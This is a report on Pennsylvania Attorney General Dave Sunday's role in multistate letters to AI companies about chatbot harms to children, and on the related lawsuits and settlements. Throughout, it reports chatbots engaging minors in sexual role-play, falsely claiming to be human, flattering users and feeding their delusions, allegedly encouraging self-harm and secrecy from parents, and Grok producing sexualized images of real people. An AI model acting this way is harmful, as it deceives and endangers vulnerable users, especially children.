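# Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday and the multistate letters on AI chatbots and child safety

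## Who is Dave Sunday, and what did the August 2025 letter tell AI companies?

Dave Sunday is a Republican prosecutor who has been attorney general of Pennsylvania since January 21, 2025. In August 2025 he signed a letter in which 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about chatbots that hold sexualized or otherwise harmful conversations with children. He later helped lead two more letters, one on chatbot safety in December 2025 and one on xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026.

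Sunday was a county prosecutor before he became attorney general. After four years in the Navy, he worked at UPS for eight years while attending college and then law school. He joined the York County district attorney's office in 2009, won election as district attorney in 2017 and took over in January 2018. WHYY's *Who is Dave Sunday, a Republican running for Pa. attorney general?* reported that his team there handled roughly 9,000 criminal cases a year. In November 2024 he beat the Democrat Eugene DePasquale by 50.8% to 46.2%. *Republican Dave Sunday wins attorney general race in Pennsylvania, beating Eugene DePasquale* (Couloumbis, 2024) called the race closely watched. His inaugural speech, *Attorney General David W. Sunday Inaugural Speech As Prepared* (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2025), dealt with violent crime, opioids and mental illness. He promised to go after child predators but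 did not mention AI.

### What a Pennsylvania attorney general can do to a company

The attorney general prosecutes some crimes and defends the state's laws in court, but usually acts against companies under a civil statute, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Law* (1968). The statute lists 21 unfair or deceptive practices. One is claiming that a product has characteristics or benefits it lacks. The last covers any other fraudulent or deceptive conduct likely to cause confusion or misunderstanding.

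To sue, the attorney general must have reason to believe that a company is using or about to use such a practice, and that a case would serve the public interest. The court can then order the company to stop. If the order is permanent, the court can also make the company return money or property gained through the violation. Each willful violation can also bring a civil penalty of up to $1,000, or up to $3,000 if the victim is 60 or older, but there is no similar increase for child victims. A company that violates an injunction faces a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, and the court may suspend or end its right to do business.

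The attorney general can also settle by accepting an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise filed with the court. The company admits nothing, but breaking the promise costs up to $5,000 per violation, and the attorney general may reopen the matter at any time.

The statute fits chatbots imperfectly because it targets deception in commerce and does not list harm to children as a violation in itself. A case would probably have to rest on something the company told families or kept from them, such as a claim that its product was suitable for teenagers. Consumers may sue themselves, but only if they bought or leased something and lost money or property as a result. The parents of a child who used a free chatbot might well not qualify, which leaves more of the enforcement to the attorney general.

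### Why attorneys general write letters first

A multistate letter sets out a position or demand that many attorneys general share, but it has no legal force of its own. Attorneys general send many of these letters through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), a nonpartisan organization of the attorneys general of the states, the District of Columbia and the US territories.

Signing a multistate letter takes little work, because an office has no complaint to draft and no evidence to prove, and states whose laws differ can still agree on a page or two of text. A letter can also help with a later lawsuit, because a company that was warned in writing will find it harder to tell a judge that it did not know of a problem. In Pennsylvania, that could affect how much the company pays, since the $1,000 and $3,000 penalties apply only to willful conduct. Some letters also include questions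 for the company, and the answers may help an office determine whether it has a case.

### The reporting behind the August letter

The letter grew out of two investigations of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, both by the reporter Jeff Horwitz.

The Wall Street Journal published his first story, about Meta AI, on April 26, 2025. The assistant is built into all three services and can take on personas and speak in their voices, including those of celebrities such as the wrestler and actor John Cena. In one test, the user claimed to be a 14-year-old girl, and the Cena persona proceeded to a graphic sexual scenario. Some user-made personas presented themselves as children and engaged in sexual role-play with adults. According to the Journal, Meta had loosened its limits to allow romantic role-play, and employees had warned that minors could access it. Fortune (2025) reported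 that Meta changed its chatbots' behavior after the story.

Sunday's first letter on the subject dates from this episode. On May 27, 2025, South Carolina Attorney General Alan Wilson and the offices of 27 other states, including Pennsylvania, wrote to Meta's chief legal officer (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). Their six questions covered whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual role-play, whether such role-play was still available, including to minors or with personas that posed as minors, and whether Meta intended to stop it. They asked for answers by June 10.

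The attorneys general made a weaker argument when they said Meta's tool had shown "awareness" that the behavior it role-played was wrong and illegal. A tester had asked the Cena persona what would happen if a police officer walked in after an encounter with a 17-year-old fan, and it described Cena's arrest for statutory rape. A language model can write such a scene simply because similar stories are common in its training text. The exchange is better evidence about Meta's safeguards, which did not stop the role-play even when the crime was named.

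Horwitz, by then at Reuters, published two more stories on August 14, 2025, both collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. He had obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what chatbot behavior to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. The document said it was acceptable "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One sample reply praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The standards prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, and stated that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

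The second story was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had declined since a stroke. He died after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real and given him an address in New York.

The standards changed the complaint by showing that the rules themselves had allowed romantic talk with children and that senior staff had approved those rules. The Journal's tests alone could have reflected a product that broke its makers' rules.

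### How Meta answered

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. Meta removed them only after Reuters asked about them. Stone said Meta's policies already prohibited content that sexualizes children, but conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent.

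That account is hard to reconcile with the approvals on the document. Outsiders could not check the correction because Meta declined to release the revised version. Meta also kept other provisions, including those that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults.

On August 15, before the attorneys general wrote, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chairs (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *‘Kids Deserve Protection’*, 2025). At the end of August, after the attorneys general had sent their letter, Meta said that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also temporarily limited which AI characters teenagers could use. Reporters, senators and 44 attorneys general had all pressed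 the company within two weeks, so nobody can credit the change to the letter alone.

### What the attorneys general argued

The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent the August 25, 2025, letter to chief executives on the coalition's behalf. The letter is about two and a half pages long, excluding signatures, and opens with the signers' "resolve to use every facet of our authority" to protect children from "predatory artificial intelligence products".

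The attorneys general use Meta as their main example. They wrote that its documents approved assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. This combines two separate parts of Reuters' reporting. The quoted words are Reuters' description of the passages that Meta deleted, while the eight-year-old appears in an example about complimenting a child's looks. The underlying charge is still accurate, since the standards did permit romantic or sensual conversation with "a child".

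To show that the problem went beyond Meta, the signers cited two lawsuits without naming them. In one, against Google, the plaintiff alleges that a highly sexualized chatbot steered a teenager toward suicide. The description fits a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy over a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Google is a co-defendant in that suit with Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots that act as friends, partners or fictional characters in continuing conversation. In the other suit, the plaintiffs allege that a Character.AI chatbot suggested to a teenager that he should kill his parents. PPC Land added that the parents had limited his screen time. Both claims were unproven at the time, and the signers presented them as allegations. Character.AI declined to comment to Reuters on the Florida case, but said that it tells users its characters are not real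 people and has placed safeguards on their conversations with children.

The letter's main legal argument is that conduct that would be unlawful or even criminal for a human "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". The signers added that what Meta's assistants were doing "appears to be prohibited by our respective criminal laws".

This is easy to accept as a moral claim, but it leaves a legal gap. Crimes of this kind generally require a person with a guilty state of mind, and a chatbot is not a person, so someone at the company must have had that state of mind. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general and one of the letter's leaders, addressed this point in his office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). He said that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that it is another matter for the people running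 a company to "adopt guidelines that affirmatively authorize grooming". In his view, the written standards tie the chatbot's output to a human decision. That reasoning applies more easily to Meta than to a company whose chatbot did the same thing against its own rules.

Reuters interviewed Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, about the standards. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces it. "Legally we don't have the answers yet," she said.

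The signers also made a case for liability that depends less on criminal law. They argued that companies profit from children's use of their products and so have a legal obligation to those children "as consumers". They added that companies are the first line of defense because they see the data on how users interact with chatbots. The argument about consumers uses the language of consumer protection, the field in which a state attorney general has the clearest power to sue. The signers cited no statute for this argument or for the criminal claim.

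Much of the rest of the letter is about social media. The signers wrote that platforms harmed children partly because "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough", a criticism of their own line of work. They expected AI's potential harms and benefits to be far greater than those of social media. They twice wished the industry success, but ended with the warning that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

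The word "knowingly" narrows that threat to companies that approve harmful behavior, or learn of it and carry on. It is less clear whether the threat covers a company that never looked, although elsewhere in the letter the signers promised to hold companies accountable for their decisions in general. Pennsylvania's attorney general could obtain an injunction without proving knowledge, but he would have to prove willfulness to collect penalties. Meta would probably worry more about an order to change its product, because the penalties would be modest for a company of its size. A hundred thousand willful violations at $1,000 each would come to $100 million, or about 0.06% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

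### What the letter left out

The August letter contains no deadline, questions or request for a reply. The signers did not call for any particular technical measure, such as age checks, content filters or outside testing. Their instructions are general: "Err on the side of child safety, always", "Don't hurt kids", and see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator". NAAG acknowledged in its press release that the letter proposed no specific enforcement actions and described it as a notification to the industry.

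Some of the signers' publicity makes the August letter sound firmer than it was. In the Tennessee release and in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), the attorneys general "demand" that company policies include guardrails against sexualizing children. Readers can infer that demand from the letter, but it does not appear in the text. The May letter to Meta was more exacting, with six questions and a two-week deadline. The August letter may have been more general because it had to suit many different companies and 44 signers. Detailed demands followed in December.

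Accounts also differ on how many companies received the letter. It lists 13 addressees: Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Google, Luka Inc., Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* lists 11, leaving out Microsoft and Nomi AI. The Illinois release lists 12, leaving out Character Technologies, which is odd because both lawsuits appear to concern chatbots on its service. The 13 names represent 12 businesses because Luka is the company behind Replika, as 9to5Mac noted in its coverage of the December letter.

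Replika told 404 Media that it shared the attorneys general's commitment and called the conduct they described "indefensible on any AI platform". It said it had designed its product only for adults and checked ages at sign-up. Meta did not immediately respond to the outlet.

### Sunday's part in it

Sunday signed the August letter but did not lead it. Republicans Skrmetti of Tennessee and Wilson of South Carolina led it with Democrats Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina. Their four signatures come first, and Sunday's is in the alphabetical list that follows. The signers came from 42 states and two territories, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, as MLex's *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions* (2025) correctly reported. Headlines about "44 states" are slightly off.

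He was, however, one of 24 state attorneys general whose offices signed both the May and August letters. The other 20 August signers, including the attorneys general of California, New York and Massachusetts, had not signed in May. Four states that signed in May, including Texas, did not sign in August.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *AG Sunday Joins Bipartisan Coalition in Putting Meta, Google, and other A.I* (2025), accurately describes Sunday's office as having "joined" the coalition. However, it lists luring users into scams among the problems that the letter describes, and the letter does not mention scams.

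In the same announcement, Sunday said that AI companies were growing "extraordinarily wealthy" while testing the technology's limits on their customers, and that children in Pennsylvania and across the country were "essentially serving as guinea pigs for Big Tech experiments". Raoul said the same day, "Children are not guinea pigs." Sunday was accusing companies of releasing products first and finding out afterwards how they affect children, a charge made less directly in the letter. A Meta employee had raised a similar objection inside the company, writing in a message quoted in the May letter that Meta should not try out such features on young people "whose brains are still not fully developed".

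## What did the letters that Sunday helped lead demand, and what came of them?

Less than four months after the August letter, Sunday helped lead another, dated December 9, 2025, to the legal representatives of the same 13 companies (Attorneys General, 2025). Unlike the August letter, it set a deadline and proposed particular measures. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) names the other leaders as Matthew Platkin of New Jersey, JB McCuskey of West Virginia and Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts. The 42 signers came from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. California did not sign, and neither did Tennessee or North Carolina, whose attorneys general had helped lead the August letter.

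Sunday's office seems to have done real work on this letter. Of the four officials who were to receive the companies' replies, two worked for him and two for Platkin. Three of the statutes cited in the footnotes are Pennsylvania's.

### What the signers meant by "sycophantic" and "delusional"

The signers define a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval". It may flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger or urge them to act on impulse. They define a delusional output as "either false or likely to mislead the user". The term includes anthropomorphic outputs, in which a chatbot presents itself as human.

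The second definition is so wide that it counts a wrong date for a battle as "delusional", a word most readers would take to describe a reply that feeds a user's delusion. Only some of the later demands are limited to harmful outputs.

The attorneys general also attributed the harm to how developers train chatbots. Training relies partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones rated highly. People often like to hear that they are right, so the model can learn to agree with them. The attorneys general cited OpenAI's May 2025 admission that unintended sycophancy can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. This is the best technical argument in the letter because it connects the harm to a choice developers make.

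### The deaths and the figures

The signers wrote that reports had "implicated" chatbots in cases involving six deaths:

- Thongbue Wongbandue, the 76-year-old New Jersey man who set out to meet a Meta chatbot
- a 35-year-old Florida man who died in an encounter with police
- a 56-year-old Connecticut man who killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself
- a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide
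- a 16-year-old boy in California who died by suicide

They added cases of domestic violence, poisoning and hospitalization for psychosis. Their sources are mostly news stories, which can show that a chatbot was involved but seldom that it caused a death. The Connecticut case comes closest to the definition of sycophancy. Inside Investigator reported that the mother's family sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had agreed with the son that people were trying to assassinate him.

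As evidence on children, the signers gave ten examples of disturbing conversations, including one in which a chatbot told a child who had stopped taking psychiatric medication how to hide this from their parents. Eight of the ten come from a single report on Character.AI by ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group, so they provide little evidence about the products of other recipients, such as Microsoft and Anthropic.

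The usage figures should also be read with caution. The signers credited the same ParentsTogether Action report for their statement that 72% of teenagers had reported an interaction with an AI chatbot. For younger children, they cited a March 2025 CBS Austin news item in which 39% of parents of children aged 5 to 8 said their child had used AI, which Sunday's office rounded to "nearly 40 percent". That question covered AI in general, not only chatbots. Another figure, that 72% of parents worried about AI's effect on their children, comes from an April 2024 article by the polling firm Barna. None of these figures measures how often children use chatbots or how many come to harm.

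### The 16 safeguards

The attorneys general asked each company to commit to 16 changes by January 16, 2026, and to say when it could meet with them. They explained few of the changes in detail, so each company would largely decide how to carry them out.

1. Write policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, and train everyone who provides feedback for RLHF. Paid raters would learn to mark down a reply that flatters the user or agrees with something false. Companies could hardly train the ordinary users whose thumbs-up clicks also shape some models.
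2. Test models before release. A developer might simulate thousands of conversations in which a user describes a growing delusion, then count how often the model goes along with it. The signers asked for "reasonable and appropriate" tests but set no pass mark.
3. Recall a product if the company cannot stop dangerous outputs. The signers pointed to a federal checklist for recalling consumer goods. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can switch it off or return to an earlier version, but it cannot retrieve a model that people have downloaded.
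4. Keep a clear warning permanently on the screen where the user types. A notice at sign-up or in the terms of service would not be enough.
5. Adopt policies against "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine users' ability to choose freely. A companion chatbot should not plead with a child who wants to log off, for instance.
6. Separate safety decisions from efforts to raise revenue. A manager with growth targets could not then overrule a safety team that wanted to delay a release.
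7. Name the executives responsible for safety, and make safety results part of how the company judges its staff. An attorney general would then know whom to question about what the company knew.
8. Accept outside scrutiny. This includes audits and child-safety assessments that regulators can see, as well as tests before release by academics or civil society groups, who could publish without the company's approval.
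9. Keep a public record of incidents, response times, fixes and complaints. The signers suggested a response within 24 hours for high-risk outputs. Because "delusional" covers any false statement, a company would have to decide which errors were serious enough to log.
10. Notify users who may have seen harmful outputs, much as companies do after a data breach. To find those users, a company would have to search private conversations.
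11. Report publicly on training data and on where a model might be biased, sycophantic or delusional. Developers often treat their training data as a trade secret and would probably resist.
12. Commit publicly to releasing safety test results before each launch, so that outsiders could read them before the public used the model.
13. Protect employees and contractors who raise concerns, and give users a complaint channel that they can use anonymously.
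14. Prevent unlawful outputs on children's accounts that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents. A second model could screen each reply before the child saw it.
15. Publish rules on whether and when the company will alert parents, police or mental health professionals to conversations about drugs, violence or self-harm. A company could technically comply with a rule that it never does so.
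16. Match conversations to the user's age, so that young children do not see the same violent and sexual material as adults.

The last of these and the protections for children's accounts work only if the company knows which users are children. The signers did not ask for age checks, so a 12-year-old who entered a false birth date could still get the adult version.

Companies could put up a warning or name an executive within weeks. Letting outsiders test their chatbots and publish the results freely would be a much bigger change. The signers could later seek the listed demands in a settlement or court order.

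### How the companies responded

No company has publicly accepted the list. Friedman (2025), in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, reported that OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter, shared the concerns and was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognize distress and calm the conversation. Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies did not reply before publication. OpenAI was describing work already under way, so its statement does not show that the letter changed anything.

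No company has publicly responded to the letter's January 16 deadline, and there is no public account of any resulting meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Companies may have answered in private.

Some states have since taken stronger measures. In June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI, according to Moon's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (2026). Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy that October, and two days later 40 attorneys general notified the court that any buyer would have to address child safety and privacy. Pennsylvania was among them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

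By then the company had restricted minors' access to some features, the clearest step any recipient took toward what the signers wanted. It is hard to credit the letter for this, because other pressure was already on the company. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) noted that several states had been investigating it since a wrongful death suit in 2024. The attorneys general also complained to the court that the restrictions were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them.

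### The argument that chatbots may already break state law

The signers argued that existing state laws require companies to warn users of risks, protect children's privacy online, and avoid marketing defective products or engaging in unfair or deceptive practices. They were "concerned" that the companies were violating these laws, but did not accuse any one company of a specific violation.

The attorneys general went further on criminal law than in their August letter, which cited no statutes. They wrote that in many states it is a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime or to coerce someone into suicide, and that it is illegal to give mental health advice without a license. As with the August letter, it would still be necessary to prove a guilty state of mind at the company. Pennsylvania's solicitation statute, which is cited in the footnotes, applies to a person who intends to promote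 the crime.

The signers also argued that a chatbot violates parental rights when it tells children to keep secrets. In support, they cited Supreme Court cases that limit what governments may do to families but do not directly bind private companies.

The civil claims are more promising, but a company would have three main defenses.

#### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits civil suits as well as prosecutions when they would punish protected speech. The leading ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the 14-year-old in Florida. The company compared its characters to those in video games and asked for dismissal partly on free-speech grounds. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reported that Judge Anne Conway refused on May 21, 2025. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech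 "at this stage". But she also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*.

Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that a claim under Florida's deceptive-practices statute also survived. Its survival is useful to attorneys general, who enforce similar statutes. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

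Free-speech advocates think she was wrong. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called her analysis "cursory" and argued that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* also reported a worry that without protection, a government could dictate what chatbots say on political questions such as gender. The dispute matters to the states' theory because, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, if chatbot output is protected speech, most injury claims would fail unless the plaintiff could prove incitement to violence.

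Two rulings in 2026 also went against AI companies. In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over a chatbot's false statements that he had committed sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that the judge relied on ordinary defamation law and left the novel questions for later. The case helps the states only a little, because defamation has long been an exception to free-speech protection and most sycophantic replies don't defame anyone.

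In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend a Minnesota law against tools that create fake nude images of real people. xAI had argued that the law restricts free speech, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department supported the company. Frank wrote that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. The December signers relied mostly on general statutes rather than laws aimed at one kind of harm, like Minnesota's.

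All three cases were at an early stage when the judges ruled. In October 2026, the free-speech defense was still in dispute in a widow's suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has also argued in that case that it had no duty to warn, which bears on the first of the four duties the signers named.

#### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online companies from liability for content that other people post. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the reply. A company might argue that the user's prompt shaped the reply. That argument is stronger when a user gives Grok a photograph and asks for a change, but Grok still makes the new image.

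State courts have more experience with social media than with chatbots. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from the state's claims about addictive features, as Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reported. If Section 230 does not protect a platform's design choices even when users make the videos, chatbot companies will find it harder to rely on it. The ruling does not bind Pennsylvania courts, however.

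#### Whether a chatbot is a "product"

Traditional product-liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. Companies argue that a chatbot is a service that delivers speech. In *Garcia*, Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app itself, not from ideas or expression within it. A missing age check counts as a defect in the app. A cruel or seductive reply is much harder to classify that way, and most of the signers' examples are replies. Plaintiffs must also prove causation, which AEI noted is difficult in suicide cases because many factors contribute.

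Sunday could avoid much of this argument by suing over what a company told parents, because Pennsylvania's consumer law covers services as well as goods. False advertising gets little First Amendment protection, and Section 230 does not cover a company's own claims. Eight states, including West Virginia, sued OpenAI on largely this theory in October 2026. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that Arizona's suit also accuses OpenAI of hiding its use of sycophancy and anthropomorphism, both called dark patterns by the December signers.

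### The January 2026 letter to xAI

The next letter went only to xAI and concerned images made with its chatbot, Grok. xAI also owns the social network X, where users could ask Grok to "undress" women and children in photographs and post the results publicly. North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) cited a New York Times count of 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, at least 41% of them sexualized images of women. That is about 1.8 million, or roughly 8,000 an hour. A separate analysis cited by the Illinois Attorney General found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day. The attorneys general also cited reports of thousands of images of children "in minimal attire".

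Sunday and other attorneys general met with xAI in January. The letter followed on January 23, and his office announced it three days later in *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI Demanding Change* (2026). He led it with the attorneys general of North Carolina, Utah and Connecticut, and 35 attorneys general signed in all. They argued that Grok's ability to make these images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", because xAI had marketed the chatbot's permissiveness. They also warned that Grok's output might violate state and federal laws on nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

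The signers asked xAI to explain how it would do four things. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* gives the most detail:

- stop Grok from producing nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM, rather than merely putting the feature behind a paywall
- remove the images that already existed
- suspend users who made them, and report them to the authorities where appropriate
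- let X users decide whether Grok may edit their content

These demands are easier to check than most of the December ones. Anyone can test whether Grok still undresses people in photographs, but outsiders cannot see whether a company has separated safety decisions from revenue. Removing the images is the hardest part, because people may have saved them and posted them elsewhere.

### What xAI changed

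xAI made its main known change before the letter went out. It said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The attorneys general accepted that the number of images appeared to have fallen, but wrote that the measures "may not have completely solved the issues", as CNHI's *Pa.'s Sunday joins AGs' call on Musk's xAI to disable chatbot* reported. They also complained that X had failed to honor some removal requests.

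The letter therefore cannot have caused the first restrictions. The meeting may have contributed, but xAI was also under pressure from others. Eight US senators had written to X and other companies on January 13, according to National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026), and California had opened its own investigation. Sunday said he was "encouraged" by xAI's willingness to meet.

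xAI has not published a reply to the four requests. Any later improvement in removals would also be hard to attribute to the letter, because the federal Take It Down Act was due to make removal on request mandatory from May 2026. In July xAI sued a Grok user over CSAM, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reported. That matches the request for action against users, but xAI was by then a defendant itself and had its own reasons to put the blame on a user. A proposed class action by women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations was still going ahead in California in September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

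## How does Sunday think AI harm should be policed, and what has his office done?

Sunday would rather persuade AI companies to add safeguards than sue them for damages after someone has been hurt. In an April 2026 interview with City & State, a political news outlet, he said his office starts by trying to get companies "to put the guardrails up before the crash happens". He said many companies want to correct their products and his office works with them to do so. He said it will use "whatever resources we have available" against those that refuse.

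Much of his case rests on the kind of harm involved, since no court award can undo a suicide. He said that chatbots are "sycophantic by design", that some had encouraged children who were contemplating suicide, and that others had posed as trained mental health professionals. He also emphasizes prevention for AI-assisted fraud, in which scammers imitate a relative's voice or tailor a story to the victim's old job. His office gave more than 1,300 public presentations in 2025 on scams and other subjects.

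The approach works only if companies believe he will sue, because otherwise they have little reason to accept expensive changes such as outside testing. Sunday told City & State that the December 2025 letter was an effort "to compel" companies to be more careful, but a letter cannot force them to do so. It is also unclear what he would treat as a refusal. In the interview, three months after the letter's January deadline, he did not name any company that had rejected its demands.

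In September 2026, after leaders of AI companies called for slower development, Sunday described their comments as "an important inflection point in this debate", according to WISR's *AG Sunday Weighs In On AI Development*. He called for strong guardrails and asked the companies to work with law enforcement to make sure their safety protocols work. In WISR's account, he did not back a slowdown or propose a particular rule.

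### Which laws he wants

Sunday is reluctant to say what a chatbot law should contain. AI "evolves so quickly", he told City & State, that legislators should first hold hearings and gather facts, and he did not want them to pass a law just to say they had passed one. He discussed three bills:

- Senate Bill 1050, which he supports, would require reporting of AI-generated CSAM. He gave the example of a teenager who uses a "nudify" app on a classmate's photograph and then shares the result.
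- Senate Bill 1090, from Senator Tracy Pennycuick, concerns chatbots. He mentioned it without endorsing it.
- House Bill 1925, from Representative Arvind Venkat, concerns AI in health care. Sunday's office testified on the subject.

Pennsylvania's two-year legislative session ended on November 30, 2026. Any of these bills that had not passed by then lapsed and would have to be reintroduced.

The only bill he endorsed deals with reporting a crime and would place no new duty on companies that make chatbots. His reason for caution is fair when a law would prescribe a technical method, which may soon be out of date. It is less persuasive for many of the measures he had already asked for in December, such as a permanent on-screen warning or a named safety executive, which would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's. Waiting also leaves his own office relying on a general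 consumer protection statute aimed mainly at deception.

### Prosecuting people who make abuse images with AI

The clearest law Sunday can use against AI harm is a criminal one, Act 125 of 2024, which was enacted before he took office. It extended Pennsylvania's felony law on CSAM to realistic AI-generated images, so prosecutors can bring a case even if the abuse shown never took place.

Sunday told City & State that most offenders take pictures of children and use AI to turn them into pornography. That makes the cases easier to defend under the Constitution. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on wholly computer-generated images, partly because no real child was involved in making them. The court did not rule on altered photographs of identifiable children.

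His office had charged at least six people under the act by November 2025. Its later statements are vaguer. The office's *Attorney General Sunday Embraces Collaboration in Combatting Harmful Tech, A.I* refers to "several individuals", and in April Sunday said the office had brought such charges "over and over again".

These prosecutions punish people who misuse AI tools but put no direct pressure on the companies that supply the tools. Sunday and his colleagues tried to apply that pressure in their January 2026 letter to xAI.

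### The Meta settlement

Sunday's largest result against a technology company concerns social media design, not AI chatbots. In August 2026, Pennsylvania and nearly every other state settled claims that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep children hooked and had failed to warn parents of the harm. Sunday inherited the case from his predecessors, as The Express' *Fighting tech's influence on kids emerges as a focus* (2026) reported. The states and Meta settled during a trial in Oakland, California, that could have brought $1.4 trillion in penalties against the company, according to the Altoona Mirror (2026).

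In Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Announces Historic Settlement with Meta*, the office listed the main changes for children:

- a combined limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, with forced pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no push notifications during school hours
- stronger age checks, content controls and parental controls
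- limits on beauty filters and visible "like" counts

An independent auditor and the states will check whether the changes work. The time limits last five years, but if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable terms, the limit becomes one hour a day on each platform for ten years. Meta admitted no violation, and the terms needed the court's approval.

None of the listed changes concerns Meta AI, the chatbot at the center of the August 2025 letter.

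Reports differ on how much Meta owes in total. Sunday's office put it at up to $17.1 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a range of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years, depending on whether other companies agree to similar changes. An Associated Press article in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), gave $18 billion. The Altoona Mirror reported $17.1 billion, but the two parts it listed, $12.7 billion at first and $5.3 billion later, add up to $18 billion. The higher figures may include payments that the lower ones leave out.

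News From The States reported that Pennsylvania's guaranteed share is $493 million, plus $23.8 million for claims over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to target political advertising. That total of about $517 million could rise to $729 million if the $493 million portion reaches its maximum of $705.2 million.

The difference of about $212 million depends on the states getting other social media companies to accept the same controls. Sunday therefore has a financial reason as well as a safety reason to press Meta's competitors. The settlement puts the money into a fund that his office may use for "any lawful purpose", including helping young people, as FOX 29's *Meta's landmark $18 billion settlement* reported.

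### The suits against TikTok and Snap

Sunday sued two of those competitors the same month, this time without other states. His office filed against TikTok in Allegheny County on August 11 and against Snap, the owner of Snapchat, in Philadelphia on August 25. He linked the TikTok case to his earlier demands on "AI producers", according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday sues TikTok over youth addictiveness*. Both suits are mainly about social media design, and only the Snap complaint includes a claim about a chatbot.

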